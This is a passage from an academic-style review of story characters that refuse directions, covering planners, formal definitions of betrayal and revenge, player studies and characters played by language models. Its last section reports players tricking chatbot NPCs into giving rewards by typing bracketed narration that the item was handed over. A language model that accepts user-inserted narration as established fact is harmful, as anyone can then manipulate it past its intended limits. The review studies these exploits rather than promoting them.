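After Siler and colleagues' planner removes the unreasonable actions, a program called the experience manager chooses among the rest to suit the story's purpose. If a character has no acceptable action left, the program waits for the player to act. All of this has to happen before play because the calculations take too long to run during a game.

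Six police officers tried the simulation. On average they rated the characters' believability above the middle of the scale, and all of them reached the best ending at least once. Siler and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether the new model caused these results.

Mitchell (2025), in *Modeling the Internal Monologue*, proposes letting the author's story emerge from the characters' reasoning. The design has three layers. The first draws on the acting theory of Konstantin Stanislavski, who taught actors to work from what their character wants. The second uses defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds only until a stronger argument defeats it. For example, the rule "honest people don't steal" could settle most cases but give way to "save your brother's life". A character that reasoned like this could perhaps tell the player which argument decided its choice. The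 third layer turns decisions into behavior. Mitchell has built one prototype for how characters pursue goals, *Oops! All Bards*, and another for how their personalities give rise to goals, *Stay Thy Blade*, but has yet to combine and evaluate them.

### When the character refuses openly

The systems differ in who notices that a direction doesn't fit, and when:

| System | Who finds the conflict | When | What happens to the plot |
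|---|---|---|---|
| Assanie's directable character | The character | When the direction arrives | The event happens, perhaps after a detour |
| Automated Story Director | The character, but only conflicts with its current activity | As it prepares to act | The event happens unless the player prevents it |
| Riedl and Young's planner | The planner | Before the story starts | The planner adds a motive or finds another plot |
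| Siler and colleagues' planner | The planner | Before play | The event happens only if the character has no better option |
| Character that refuses openly | The character, or a drama manager that checks its motives | When the order arrives or during the plan | The event doesn't happen, and the story needs another way forward |

For an author who can plan everything in advance, an intentional planner has a clear advantage over a character that refuses. It detects that a motive is missing while there is still time to write a scene that supplies one. It can also include refusals in the plot. In a longer version of Riedl and Young's castle story, the princess loves the knight and refuses to marry the king, who locks her in the tower for it. The knight then kills the king, so her refusal leads to the ending the author wanted.

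The planner has less of an advantage when a player can change the characters. Suppose the planner has given the companion a good reason to rob the merchant, but during the game the merchant saves the brother's life. A plan made before play may not allow for this, and it soon becomes impractical to prepare an alternative for every such event. If the companion can check the direction against its motives, it can tell the drama manager that it no longer has a reason to steal. If it objects as soon as the direction arrives, the drama manager still has time to give the job to a character who does have a reason, as the Automated Story Director can when it replaces Hassan with the conspirator.

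## Betrayal, revenge and justice as changes of intention

A companion that no longer has a reason to steal can drop that goal, but it then needs a new one for the rest of the story. If it lost the goal because somebody let it down, it may want revenge. Amos-Binks and colleagues therefore defined betrayal, revenge and justice in terms that a planning program can check. In their example, *Prison*, the player controls a warden who breaks a promise to Smith, a prisoner controlled by the program, and Smith has to find a new goal.

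### When an agent reconsiders

The definitions use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of an agent. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, and desires are states of the world it would like. Intentions are the desires it has committed itself to bringing about. Smith might like to be free, rich and popular, but intend only to clear his name. A BDI agent repeats this loop:

1. It observes what has just happened.
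2. It updates its beliefs.
3. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions.
4. If so, it lists the options its beliefs now leave open and commits itself to some of them.
5. If its plan no longer suits its beliefs and intentions, it makes a new one.

The loop doesn't specify when the agent should reconsider. In *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007), Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge wrote that theorists had had some success in studying how beliefs change but had hardly considered how intentions change.

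In *Plan-Based Intention Revision* (2018), Amos-Binks and Young proposed that a story character should reconsider its goal when a complication arises, but give the goal up only if it believes the goal is no longer achievable. They thought that story planners had produced two kinds of character, neither of which captures how intentions change. A "conscious rationalizer" can justify its intention with an airtight sequence of causes and effects, while a "fairweather" character drops its intention as soon as something goes wrong.

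### The warden breaks his promise

At the start of *Prison*, Smith intends to be exonerated and the warden intends Smith to have a trial. The plan has six steps: Smith befriends the warden, they agree on a shared plan, Smith embezzles money, he requests a trial, the warden approves the trial, and Smith testifies and clears his name.

A *causal link* connects two steps when the first brings about a fact that the second needs. Amos-Binks and colleagues write it *s* –*p*→ *u*, where step *s* makes *p* true and step *u* requires *p*. In this plan, the warden's approval gives Smith the trial at which he can testify:

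ApproveTrial –hasTrial(Smith)→ Testify

A *threat* to the link is another step that could happen between *s* and *u* and would make *p* false. If the warden could cancel a trial he had approved, cancelling it would be a threat. An *exceptional action* is a step by the player that poses such a threat to something a later step in the plan needs.

The player now denies the trial instead of approving it, because the warden would rather retire rich. Each event from here on, and some before it, meets one of the formal conditions:

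| Event | Condition it meets |
|---|---|
| Smith makes friends with the warden | Smith's intention is *active*: he has taken a step toward exoneration but not the last one |
| The two agree on a plan | The fact sharedPlan becomes true for their goal |
| The warden denies the trial | This is an exceptional action, because Smith can't testify without a trial |
| Smith learns of the denial | He has a *reconsidered intention*, ⟨*I*, ε⟩, where *I* is his intention and ε is the effect that threatens it |
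| Smith finds no other way to be exonerated | His goal is *unachievable*: no plan leads to it from what he believes |
| Smith adopts a different goal | This is an *intention revision* |

The denial fits the definition of a threat a little awkwardly, because a threat undoes a fact that an earlier step has established. Here the warden never establishes the fact, but the result is the same for Smith.

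An intention revision is a pair ⟨*I*ᴿ, *I*′⟩, the intention he reconsidered and the one that replaces it. If *g*(*I*) is the goal of an intention and AGENT(*I*) is the character who has it, then:

- *g*(*I*ᴿ) is unachievable
- *g*(*I*′) ≠ *g*(*I*ᴿ)
- AGENT(*I*′) = AGENT(*I*ᴿ)

Whether a goal is unachievable depends on what the character believes and on which actions the designers have written. If the warden falsely tells Smith that the court has closed permanently, Smith will give up a goal he could still achieve. If the designers add an action for appealing the denial, Smith will find a new plan and keep his intention instead of seeking revenge. A designer who wants a vengeful Smith must therefore leave him no reasonable alternative.

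Smith's new goal must also lead to the author's required ending, in which Smith is content. The author did not require him to be exonerated, so the story can still reach this ending after the player's betrayal. Amos-Binks and colleagues give Smith two ways to get there, both of which keep the warden from retiring rich. He can take revenge by making errors in the accounts of the warden's embezzlement scheme, or he can seek justice by reporting the scheme to the US tax authority, which investigates the warden and has him convicted.

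### What counts as betrayal, revenge or justice

Each definition concerns a character's *subplan*, *T*(*I*), the set of steps the character takes toward the goal of intention *I*. The subplan is part of the intention frame that Riedl and Young's planner uses.

In plain words, a character betrays another when they have a shared plan and one of them pursues something else that wrecks it. The printed definition of a *betrayed intention* is a pair ⟨*I*ₐ, *I*ᵦ⟩ that meets three conditions:

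- an effect of *T*(*I*ₐ) threatens *T*(*I*ᵦ)
- sharedPlan(*g*(*I*ᵦ)) is true
- AGENT(*I*ₐ) = AGENT(*I*ᵦ)

The equals sign in the definition is almost certainly a misprint for ≠. Amos-Binks and colleagues describe betrayal as happening between two agents, and in *Prison* the warden's plan to retire rich threatens Smith's plan to be exonerated. With the equals sign, that pair would not be a betrayal. The printed version could still fit the story if both intentions were the warden's, since his wish to retire rich also defeats his earlier intention to help Smith, but the definition would then leave out the person he betrays.

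Even with ≠, the definition is too broad, because sharedPlan records a goal but not who agreed to it. Suppose a clerk who has never met Smith throws away the trial papers while clearing a desk. The clerk is a different agent, the clerk's plan threatens Smith's, and Smith's goal has a shared plan, so the definition counts this as betrayal. Recording the parties as well, as in sharedPlan(Smith, warden, *g*), would exclude the clerk. The designers would also have to decide what counts as sharing a goal. The action that creates a shared plan requires both characters to pursue the same goal, but Smith wants to be exonerated and the warden wants him to have a trial.

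A character takes revenge by spoiling the plan of someone who earlier spoiled theirs. A *revengeful intention* is a pair ⟨*I*ₐ, *I*ᵦ⟩ such that:

- an effect of *T*(*I*ₐ) threatens *T*(*I*ᵦ)
- AGENT(*I*ᵦ) earlier performed an exceptional action with effect ε
- ε made AGENT(*I*ₐ) reconsider an intention

Smith is AGENT(*I*ₐ) here, and the warden is AGENT(*I*ᵦ). Amos-Binks and colleagues explain that the avenger adopts the intention to foil the offender, but none of the conditions requires this. If Smith decided to escape and knocked a lamp onto the warden's ledgers on his way out, he would satisfy all three, though an audience would call that luck. The definition could exclude this case by requiring that Smith's goal be the failure of the warden's goal.

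A *just intention* is a single intention *I* with two conditions:

- *g*(*I*) = servedJustice(AGENT₂)
- AGENT₂ earlier performed an exceptional action whose effect made AGENT(*I*) reconsider an intention

Smith wants the warden to face justice in whatever form the story's value system provides. Amos-Binks and colleagues distinguish this from revenge, which deliberately subverts that value system. The program can't distinguish the two by itself, so the designers have to specify which events make servedJustice true. These events could include a conviction, a public apology or a duel.

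People won't always agree on that list. Amos-Binks and colleagues cite Carl Lee Hailey, from the film *A Time to Kill*, as an example of justice. Hailey shoots the men who raped his daughter, and a jury acquits him. By the researchers' own distinction, the shooting looks more like revenge, though the acquittal suggests that his neighbors' value system allowed it.

The definitions also don't determine which reply Smith chooses. A designer could base the choice on Smith's motivation, so that a law-abiding Smith goes to the tax authority and a bitter one alters the accounts. In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) treat such ties as a normal result of revising intentions. In one of their examples, two agents each intend to do the same thing and then learn that exactly one of them must do it. Nothing favors either agent, so their method returns both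 possible revisions. A drama manager could use a similar set of options to choose the reply that suits the plot.

### Chains of rebellion

When the sad bot or the cowardly companion refuses an order, the matter usually ends there. But in *Prison*, one character's defection gives another a reason to act. Aha and Coman describe rebellion in terms of a rebel and an "interactor", the agent it rebels against. The warden is the rebel when he denies the trial, and Smith is the rebel when he responds. Amos-Binks and colleagues call this a "chain of rebellion" and note that Aha and Coman's account doesn't cover it.

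A chain like this gives the player's conduct consequences. If a player promises a companion half the treasure and then keeps it all, the companion could follow every order for the next hour but lead the party past the only safe campsite. A program that only checked orders against motives would find no conflict in the order "lead us north".

Smith could be betrayed only because he relied on somebody else. Motamed and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a set of intentions can be coherent. The set is weakly coherent if the agents have some combination of strategies that would fulfill all the intentions. It is strongly coherent if each agent or group can fulfill its own intention whatever the others do. In their example, Bob intends to write the introduction to a paper and then discuss the finished draft, but he can't unless Alice first writes a proof. His intention is only weakly coherent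 with the rest, and so is Smith's intention to be exonerated. A character who accepted only strongly coherent intentions would be safe from betrayal but would never trust anyone.

As printed, the definitions allow only short chains of revenge and justice. Both require an earlier exceptional action by the offender, and only the player can perform one. Smith can therefore take revenge on the warden, who is the player, but a guard who loses his savings because of Smith's accounting errors would have no formal grounds for revenge on Smith. Two families of NPCs couldn't have a feud either. Letting any character perform an exceptional action would remove this limit, and nothing else in the definitions seems to depend on restricting these actions to the player.

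Smith also hides his revenge. He goes on keeping the warden's books, and neither he nor the warden announces a rebellion before acting. Coman and Aha's *AI Rebel Agents* (2018) allows for such concealment, since it considers rebels that give deceptive as well as sincere justifications. In a film, the audience can watch Smith alter the figures while the warden suspects nothing. In *Prison* the player is the warden, so anything Smith hides from the warden is also hidden from the audience. A player who reaches retirement and finds the account empty may think the game has a bug. The story would have to reveal what Smith did, perhaps in a letter that arrives after he has gone.

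Smith's revenge is hard to classify. Aha and Coman distinguish explicit rebellion, such as a child's visible anger, from implicit rebellion, such as giving an opinion that differs from everyone else's. Amos-Binks and colleagues class all three behaviors as explicit because they change what the agent does and not just what it thinks. Smith's errors have an observable effect, but the warden isn't supposed to recognize them as a protest. Amos-Binks and colleagues also class revenge as inward-oriented, meaning that the rebel changes its own behavior and doesn't try to prevent someone else's. Yet Smith makes the errors to stop the warden from getting what he wants.

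Amos-Binks and colleagues doubt that such acts fit the earlier work by Aha and Coman, which concerned constructive refusals, meaning those that support something and don't merely oppose it. An engineer who won't release a dangerous product, for example, is protecting its users. Smith's false accounts protect nobody, and he makes them to hurt the warden. Reporting the warden is easier to defend because it also stops a crime, though Smith took part in the embezzlement and may fare badly in an investigation.

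Revenge may not be disobedience. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* against confusing true disobedience with behavior that merely fails to conform. The warden breaks an agreement rather than an order. Smith disobeys only if someone has told him to keep accurate accounts, and his report to the tax authority need not violate any order. "Rebellion" here covers any hostile departure from what the other party expected, which is useful for generating plots but looser than refusing an order because it conflicts with one's motives.

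### Dropping a goal that is still within reach

The warden's change of mind doesn't meet the definition of an intention revision. He intended Smith to have a trial and could still make that happen by approving the request, but he drops the goal because he now prefers another. This isn't a problem in *Prison*, because the player controls the warden and can do anything the game allows. But if the program controlled the warden, the rule that lets Smith give up on exoneration would not let the warden betray him.

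The same problem affects characters with better motives, such as the knight who learns that the amulet is keeping a child alive. A motivation discrepancy may make her reconsider, but under the definition of intention revision, she could not drop a goal she can still achieve.

Part of the answer may be in the theory behind the definitions. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque also describe intentions that depend on an agent's other beliefs and goals, and that the agent can give up when the reason for them disappears. The knight could intend to get the amulet only as long as she believes that nobody will suffer for it. Once she learns about the girl, she can drop the goal without first having to find it impossible. Cohen and Levesque also let one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about another's, which fits Smith's case. He could intend to go on embezzling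 only while he believes that the warden means to help him.

Motamed and colleagues also count changed priorities among the reasons for revising an intention, along with new information and further thought about what one can do. A designer who accepts changed priorities as a reason has to prevent the fairweather character from returning. If any attractive alternative can change a companion's priorities, the companion will abandon the player for the next person who offers an interesting task.

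In an experiment in *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) gave a rescue vehicle the task of saving a particular victim before a deadline. The vehicle may come across other victims on the way. Their "utilitarian-deontic" agent turns aside for a nearby victim if that improves its score and the victim isn't in a hazard zone, which the agent has a rule against entering. Their "dutiful" agent also checks whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

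The score adds 50 points for each victim on board and subtracts 100 for each death and one for each unit of time. Suppose the assigned victim is John, and another victim, Sheila, is five steps away in a safe area. If nothing else changes, picking her up adds 50 − 5 = 45 points, so the utilitarian-deontic agent goes to her. It calculates the score only up to the moment when Sheila is on board, so it doesn't count John's death if he dies after that, before the vehicle can reach him. It therefore abandons him without having weighed his life against hers.

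Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran both agents on the same 1,000 random maps. In the version where driving through hazards took no extra time, the results were:

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued | Average number of victims rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | 1.361 |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | 1.540 |

The dutiful agent, which kept its commitment, also saved more people overall. Some of its advantage may come from wandering less, because it could make at most one extra rescue per mission while the other agent had no such limit. Still, a check like the dutiful agent's would suit a loyal companion, which could help a stranger on the road as long as it could keep its promise to the player. The check wouldn't help the knight, who objects to the task itself.

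Some planners generate related kinds of plot. Fendt (2014), in *Leveraging Intention Revision in Narrative Planning to Create Suspenseful Stories*, described IRIS, a system in which the protagonist revises their intentions. Porteous and Lindsay (2019), in *Protagonist vs Antagonist PROVANT*, generated stories by having an antagonist plan against the protagonist, and viewers could clearly recognize who played which role. Smith's revenge requires this ability to plan against someone, as well as a record of who wronged him.

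The definitions of betrayal, revenge and justice seem never to have been implemented. In 2019, Amos-Binks and colleagues said they would next build a working program and test whether readers understand the characters' changes of intention. Dannenhauer, one of the three researchers, lists a second paper from that year, *Intention Dynamics of Rebel Agent Behavior*, but no later work on the three behaviors in entries up to July 2024. Another of the three, Aha, went on to build the rescue agents with Muñoz-Avila and Rizzo. Those agents can leave a victim they were sent to save, but the victim cannot resent them for it.

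## How readers and players judge characters that follow their own motives

The case for rebel agents depends on the claim that a character seems more believable if its own motives can make it refuse orders. Testing such a character means finding out whether its audience understands why it acted, finds it believable, and enjoys the result. The answers can differ. For example, a player may understand that a companion won't steal because it is honest, yet find such strict honesty unrealistic or wish they had chosen a different companion.

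A bug in a game called *The Best Laid Plans* shows that a character can have clear motives and still behave absurdly. In *Intentionality and Conflict in The Best Laid Plans Interactive Narrative Virtual Environment*, Ware and Young (2016) describe a town guard who wants to kill criminals and find something to eat, but has no money. At the start of every story, he walked to the tavern, stole some food, ate it, and then killed himself because the theft had made him a criminal. Every step served one of his goals, so the planning program accepted the plan. Ware and Young fixed this by banning him from the tavern. They suggest that it would be better to rank a character's motives, so that a guard who cares more about justice than food would go hungry.

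Researchers don't always separate understanding from believability. In his doctoral dissertation on narrative planning, Riedl defines a character as believable if the audience perceives its actions as motivated by the character's beliefs, desires and traits. The guard would probably meet that definition. Most experiments on story characters have measured something close to this kind of believability, and fewer have asked whether people enjoyed themselves.

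### How QUEST predicts readers' answers

Story researchers often test understanding with QUEST, a model of how people answer questions about a story, which Graesser, Lang and Roberts published in 1991. It represents what a reader has understood as a graph of events and characters' goals. In one of their examples, a dragon kidnaps a Czar's three daughters, and three heroes hear their cries and rescue them. The graph can contain five kinds of link:

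- *Initiate.* An event gives a character a goal. The heroes hear the cries and want to rescue the daughters.
- *Reason.* One goal serves another. The heroes want to fight the dragon in order to rescue the daughters.
- *Outcome.* A goal leads to an event. The heroes want to fight the dragon, and they fight it.
- *Consequence.* One event leads to another. The heroes beat the dragon, and the daughters are free.
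- *Implies.* One event means that something else is true. If the daughters are back in the palace, the dragon no longer has them.

QUEST has a search procedure for each type of question. To answer "Why did the heroes fight the dragon?", it starts at the fight and goes back to the goal of fighting, then to any larger goal that the fight serves, and then to the event that gave the heroes that goal. This search reaches "because they wanted to rescue the daughters" and "because they heard the cries", so QUEST predicts that readers will consider these good answers. It doesn't reach "because the Czar rewarded them", so QUEST predicts that readers will consider this a poor one. Readers then rate each answer on a four-point scale. If their ratings match the predictions, they probably understood the story in roughly the way the graph describes.

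Riedl and Young used QUEST to test their intentional planner, which gives every character a reason for each deliberate action. They compared its *Aladdin* story with one that an ordinary planner generated from the same starting situation. In the intentional planner's story, Aladdin fetches the lamp because Jafar orders him to and kills the genie because it frightens him. He does both in the other story too, but without a reason. Thirty-two computer science students each read one version and rated possible answers to "why" questions about it.

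| Average rating, from 1 to 4 | Ordinary planner | Intentional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Answers QUEST predicted to be good | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| Answers QUEST predicted to be poor | 1.30 | 1.19 |

Both differences favor the intentional planner, but they are small. The difference for poor answers was statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the difference for good answers fell just short of significance (p < 0.0585). Riedl and Young used one-tailed tests, which only look for a difference in the expected direction. Neither result would have been significant with the more common two-tailed tests.

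The intentional version of the text was also longer and stated some motives outright, for example that Aladdin wants the genie to die. Riedl and Young believe that readers would have inferred the motives anyway, but acknowledge that a proper test would have to leave such sentences out. The experiment may therefore show only that people can remember a motive they have just read.

Readers of the ordinary version tended to accept a motive as a good explanation if nothing in the story ruled it out. Riedl and Young speculate that audiences keep several explanations in mind until the story disproves them. This partly helps designers, since players may see a motive in a companion that has none. If a companion stops outside a merchant's house because it can't find a path to the door, a player may think its conscience stopped it. But players may also misread a companion that does have a conscience.

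Aladdin is also obedient, so even if the experiment shows that a motive helps readers understand him, it doesn't show the same for characters who rebel.

### Questions about a change of mind

The original tests of QUEST did not include stories in which characters change their intentions. In 2018, Amos-Binks and Young proposed three kinds of question for such stories. Readers should agree that an event convinced the character that the old goal was out of reach, and that this event also led to the new goal. They should reject the suggestion that the character adopted the new goal in order to achieve the old one. For example, a reader who thinks that Smith falsifies the warden's accounts to get his trial has not noticed that Smith has given up on the trial. The two-page paper describes the test but reports no participants or results. Amos-Binks and Young planned to start with handwritten stories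 and then use stories translated from a planner's output.

Amos-Binks and colleagues extended this to betrayal, revenge and justice in 2019. They wrote twelve pairs of questions and answers about *Prison*, predicting that readers would call eight of the answers good and four bad. Some of the pairs, slightly reworded, are:

| Behavior | Question | Answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | Why did the warden deny Smith's trial? | He wanted to retire rich | Good |
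| Betrayal | Why did the warden deny Smith's trial? | He wanted to exonerate Smith | Bad |
| Revenge | Why did Smith want revenge? | The warden betrayed him | Good |
| Revenge | Why did Smith want revenge? | He wanted to be exonerated | Bad |
| Justice | Why did Smith want justice? | The warden betrayed him | Good |

They don't seem to have published any results.

The questions about revenge would have made the test too easy. A reader might well attribute Smith's accounting errors to bad arithmetic, then learn from the question "Why did Smith want revenge?" that they were deliberate. "Why did Smith make errors in the accounts?" would be a better question, because readers could answer it correctly only if they had already recognized the revenge.

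### Showing personality through choice

A motive is easier to see if the audience knows what else the character could have done. In *A Choice-Based Model of Character Personality in Narrative*, Bahamón and Young give the example of Amos, a farmer who needs to pay for an operation to save his son's life. He could ask his friends for money, take out a loan, sell his only tractor or rob the bank. In one ending he sells the tractor, and in the other he robs the bank. They argue that readers learn something about Amos from the robbery because they know he had honest options.

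They later built this idea into a story generator called Mask. When a character adopts a new goal, Mask works out different ways to achieve it and checks how each would affect the other characters' goals. A disagreeable character tends to choose a way that stops others from getting what they want. Mask also records the option that suits the character least, so the narrator can mention what the character chose not to do.

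Bahamón and Young (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Generative Method for the Expression of Personality*, tested whether readers notice the personality that Mask, a story-generating program, is designed to express. Each participant read three stories of about twenty sentences and answered questions about the main character. In half of the groups, the main character was agreeable in one story, disagreeable in another, and disagreeable until a kind last action in the third. The traits readers saw correlated significantly with the ones the stories were meant to convey. However, the researchers picked the stories by hand from Mask's output and tested only agreeableness.

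When a companion refuses an order, the player knows what it turned down without a narrator pointing it out, because they gave the order, but they may not know why it refused. In *A Plan-Based Personality Model for Story Characters* (Shirvani and Ware, 2019), a sick man called Tom can break into an alchemist's shop, steal a recipe and make his own medicine. The model chooses this plan for a highly conscientious Tom, because it is short and he does everything himself, and also for an introverted Tom, because he doesn't have to meet anyone. Similarly, a companion that won't burgle a house could be honest, cowardly or lazy. A player would have to see it accept a dangerous but honest job, or hear its reasons, to know which.

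### Characters that break expectations

A refusal can also surprise the player, and surprise seems to help some aspects of believability and harm others. Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025) studied this in *Breaking players' expectations*, using characters from *Ghost Recon Breakpoint*, a Ubisoft military shooter. They made four silent videos in which the main character meets either a soldier or a civilian, who either attacks or surrenders. Players expect soldiers to attack and civilians to surrender, so two of the videos go against their expectations.

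In the first experiment, 102 players, 91 of them men, watched the videos online. They rated the characters that matched expectations as more intelligent, more predictable and easier to understand. In the second, participants first played two missions at Ubisoft's offices in Paris and then rated the same videos. The mismatched characters now did better on some measures:

| Rating in the second experiment | Higher for | Share of variation explained by the match |
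|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Matching characters | 34% |
| Easy to understand | Matching characters | 11% |
| Sensible | Matching characters | 11% |
| Draws attention | Mismatched characters | 8% |
| Has a personality | Mismatched characters | 1% |

Predictability, attention and personality are items on the same believability scale, so a single believability score could hide these opposite effects. A companion that refuses an order might seem to players to have more personality but make less sense. However, the gain in personality here was tiny, and the loss in predictability was large.

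The missions showed that people can get used to unexpected behavior if it is consistent. Some participants met only characters who matched expectations, some met only soldiers who surrendered and civilians who attacked, and the rest met an unpredictable mixture. Those who met only reversed characters learned to expect them and later rated them as more believable than the other participants did. Those who met the mixture became less certain about whom to shoot. They also had larger skin responses than those who met only reversed characters, which Poivet and colleagues interpret as a sign of stress. Heart rates did not differ.

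The study is only indirect evidence about refusal because its characters weren't taking orders. But it suggests that an honest companion should refuse the first order to steal and every similar order after it, so that the player can learn what to expect. The sad bot, however, will seem as unpredictable as the mixed soldiers and civilians unless players notice the box that upsets it.

### Players who don't get their way

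In *The Best Laid Plans*, the player controls a goblin sent by his master to fetch a bottle of hair tonic. The player first acts out a complete plan while the other characters take no initiative, then watches the goblin carry it out while the others pursue their own goals. A bandit may kill him for the tonic, or a guard may kill him for stealing it. If he dies, time rewinds to just before his death and the player has to find a way around the problem.

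Ware and Young tested three versions of the game on 64 players. In one, the characters never acted on their own, so the player's first plan always worked. In another, the planner Glaive chose actions that served the characters' goals. In the third, the characters followed rules a researcher had written by hand. Players of the Glaive version agreed more strongly than players of the passive version that the characters were following their own goals, reacting to the player's actions and trying to get in the way. Ratings of the Glaive and hand-written versions did not differ significantly, but with only 21 or 22 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

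The result may be due to the characters' activity rather than their motives. A character that does anything will seem to have more goals of its own than one that stands still. Ware and Young considered a version in which everyone who could attack the goblin would do so at once, with or without a reason. Comparing it with the planner's version would have separated the effect of motive from that of opposition alone. They dropped it because they expected it to be so tedious that too few players would finish. Most players of each of the three versions agreed that the characters had good reasons for their actions, even in the version where the characters never acted on their own. Ware and Young suspect that the players of that version didn't know how to answer, though these players may also have been as generous as Riedl and Young's readers.

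The published results don't cover believability or enjoyment, but there are some hints about frustration. Players found it tedious to switch between planning and watching. After feedback on an early version, Ware and Young also made the planner favor stories in which about three-quarters of the player's plan succeeds before the goblin dies, because they wanted players to see as much of their own plan as possible.

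A serious objection to companions that refuse orders is that they frustrate players. Players expect a bandit to get in their way, and beating him is part of the game. But ordering a companion to help may be the only way to pick a lock or reach a ledge, so when the companion refuses, the player loses some control over the game. A refusal that makes the companion more believable could therefore make the game worse.

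The objection is weaker if the player can influence the companion's decision. *Composing Social Interactions via Social Games* (Shapiro, Tanenbaum and colleagues, 2015) describes *Breaking Bread*, a training simulation built around this kind of influence. The player is a US soldier who accompanies and advises a local soldier leading a house search in a foreign village. The local soldier is arrogant and handles the homeowner's belongings, and he may carry on after the player asks him to stop.

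Each character's motives get points from rules, and the points add up. Some of the rules are:

| Situation | Motive | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The character's bond with someone is weak | Get closer to that person | 2 |
| A friend has a friend whom the character isn't close to | Get closer to that person | 3 |
| The character is arrogant and doesn't yet dominate someone | Gain authority over that person | 6 |
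| Someone touches the character's things without permission | Regain authority over that person | 8 |

Suppose the homeowner has befriended the player but not the local soldier, who is the player's ally. The first two rules give the homeowner 2 + 3 = 5 points for getting closer to the soldier. If the soldier then picks up bread that he is only supposed to look at, the homeowner gets 8 points for regaining authority, so he now cares more about standing up to the soldier than about befriending him. The program repeats this calculation every second and then chooses an action that suits the character's strongest motives. Similar rules determine whether a character accepts or refuses the player's request for an object.

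The player can't make the homeowner cooperate, but can return his bow, accept the fruit he offers and call the local soldier away from the bread. The homeowner will then probably open his cabinets when asked. If the player does none of this, the homeowner becomes furious and his son throws both soldiers out. The player has less direct control than in a game with obedient characters, but more ways to affect how the characters respond.

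*Prom Week*, an earlier game about high-school students, makes refusal part of the puzzle. The player has one student try something with another, such as asking them out, and the other student may refuse. The player then has to change how the two feel about each other before trying again. In the commercial game *The Sims*, a character in a bad mood may refuse to study or exercise, but will usually do so after a meal and some sleep.

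A companion that refuses to steal because it is honest is harder to win over than one that refuses because it is tired, since rest won't change its mind. If a single refusal can block the whole game, players have good reason to be annoyed. Designers can avoid this by providing another way to reach the same goal, such as buying the amulet the companion won't steal or hiring someone less scrupulous. The refusal then makes the task harder, but the player still decides what to do next.

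### Testing a companion that refuses

None of these experiments compares a companion that refuses with one that obeys but is otherwise the same. Such a comparison would need more than two versions, since players might like any companion that occasionally says no. Suppose that players lead an honest companion through an hour-long adventure and have reasons to give it both honest and dishonest orders. A researcher could assign each player to one of four companions:

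- One obeys every order without comment.
- One refuses dishonest orders.
- One refuses equally often, but at random.
- One obeys dishonest orders with visible reluctance.

Comparing a companion that refuses orders because of its motives with one that refuses at random shows whether the motive matters or players just enjoy some resistance. Comparing it with one that obeys reluctantly shows whether the companion needs to refuse at all. Its refusals should also make the player lose something, such as gold or time, because otherwise the comparisons can't show whether players will put up with its scruples.

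The researcher could test understanding by asking players why the companion refused or hesitated, without mentioning honesty. Players could also predict how it would respond to a new order. The response is harder to guess than a motive, and predicting it would show whether players had learned what the companion is like. The researcher should report each item on the believability scale separately, given the opposite effects in the Ubisoft study. Players should then rate their enjoyment and sense of control, and say whether they would take the same companion on another adventure.

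The experiment would need many more players than most of the earlier ones. It would take about 64 players per version, or 256 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions. If players found the reluctant companion, which complains but obeys, just as believable as the one that refuses, and enjoyed the game more with it, most designers would have little reason to let their characters refuse.

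## Characters played by language models

Designers can now create an honest companion by describing it in ordinary English instead of writing rules, intensities or planning methods. They might describe a squire who is loyal to the player but will never steal. This description, called the prompt, goes to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that continues whatever text it receives. When the player types or says something, the model writes the squire's reply.

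In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 a prompt of a few lines to play a girl called Lily. When they asked whether she could look out of a window, she described a street, a few trees and a squirrel, none of which anyone had written in advance. A squire made in the same way can discuss an order that no designer foresaw, but his refusal is harder to predict than a scripted character's.

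### A motive in the same text as the order

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the character's reply in round *t* of a conversation as

*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

Here *p* is the character description, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, *u*ₜ is what the player has just said, and *f* is the model. A built-in directive is a function that only detects forbidden states, and this formula contains no such function. The model may well have the squire refuse an order to steal, since a story about an honest squire would probably continue that way. But no separate step compares the order with his honesty, so the designers have no result to check afterwards.

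The player's words also enter the same text as the description. Sun and Gualeni point out that a user could simply type that there are auroras outside Lily's window. Older text games had a world model, which recorded what existed and the rules, and a parser, which interpreted the player's commands. Typing the same statement in such a game would have no effect. A language model does both jobs, so a player can make something true in the game by stating it.

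Some NPCs in the online role-playing game *Where Winds Meet* are chatbots that ask players for favors, such as finding a lost object. Kicevski (2025) reported in *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* that players confused these NPCs into giving them gifts. The NPCs describe their own actions in brackets, and according to GosuGamers, players found that they could do the same. A player who typed in brackets that they were handing over the missing object got the reward without looking for it. Repeating the NPC's last few words as a question also worked if the player kept it up for long enough.

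The NPC wanted its object back, and the conversation now contained a line in which it got it, so these players didn't have to talk the NPC out of anything. The same trick could work on an honest companion who refuses to steal a merchant's amulet. If the player types that the merchant smiles and gives the companion the amulet, taking it is no longer theft.

### Staying in character

Language models have a reputation for agreeing with their users, which would be a serious fault in a character meant to refuse. A character description can reduce this tendency. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personalities, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and asked them to agree with a wide range of opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personalities agreed more often. Those nine models also agreed less on average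 with a personality than without one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average agreement score fell from 0.36 to 0.05, where 1 means agreeing every time. However, these personalities were ordinary people rather than game characters, and disputing an opinion is easier than refusing an order from someone the story depends on.

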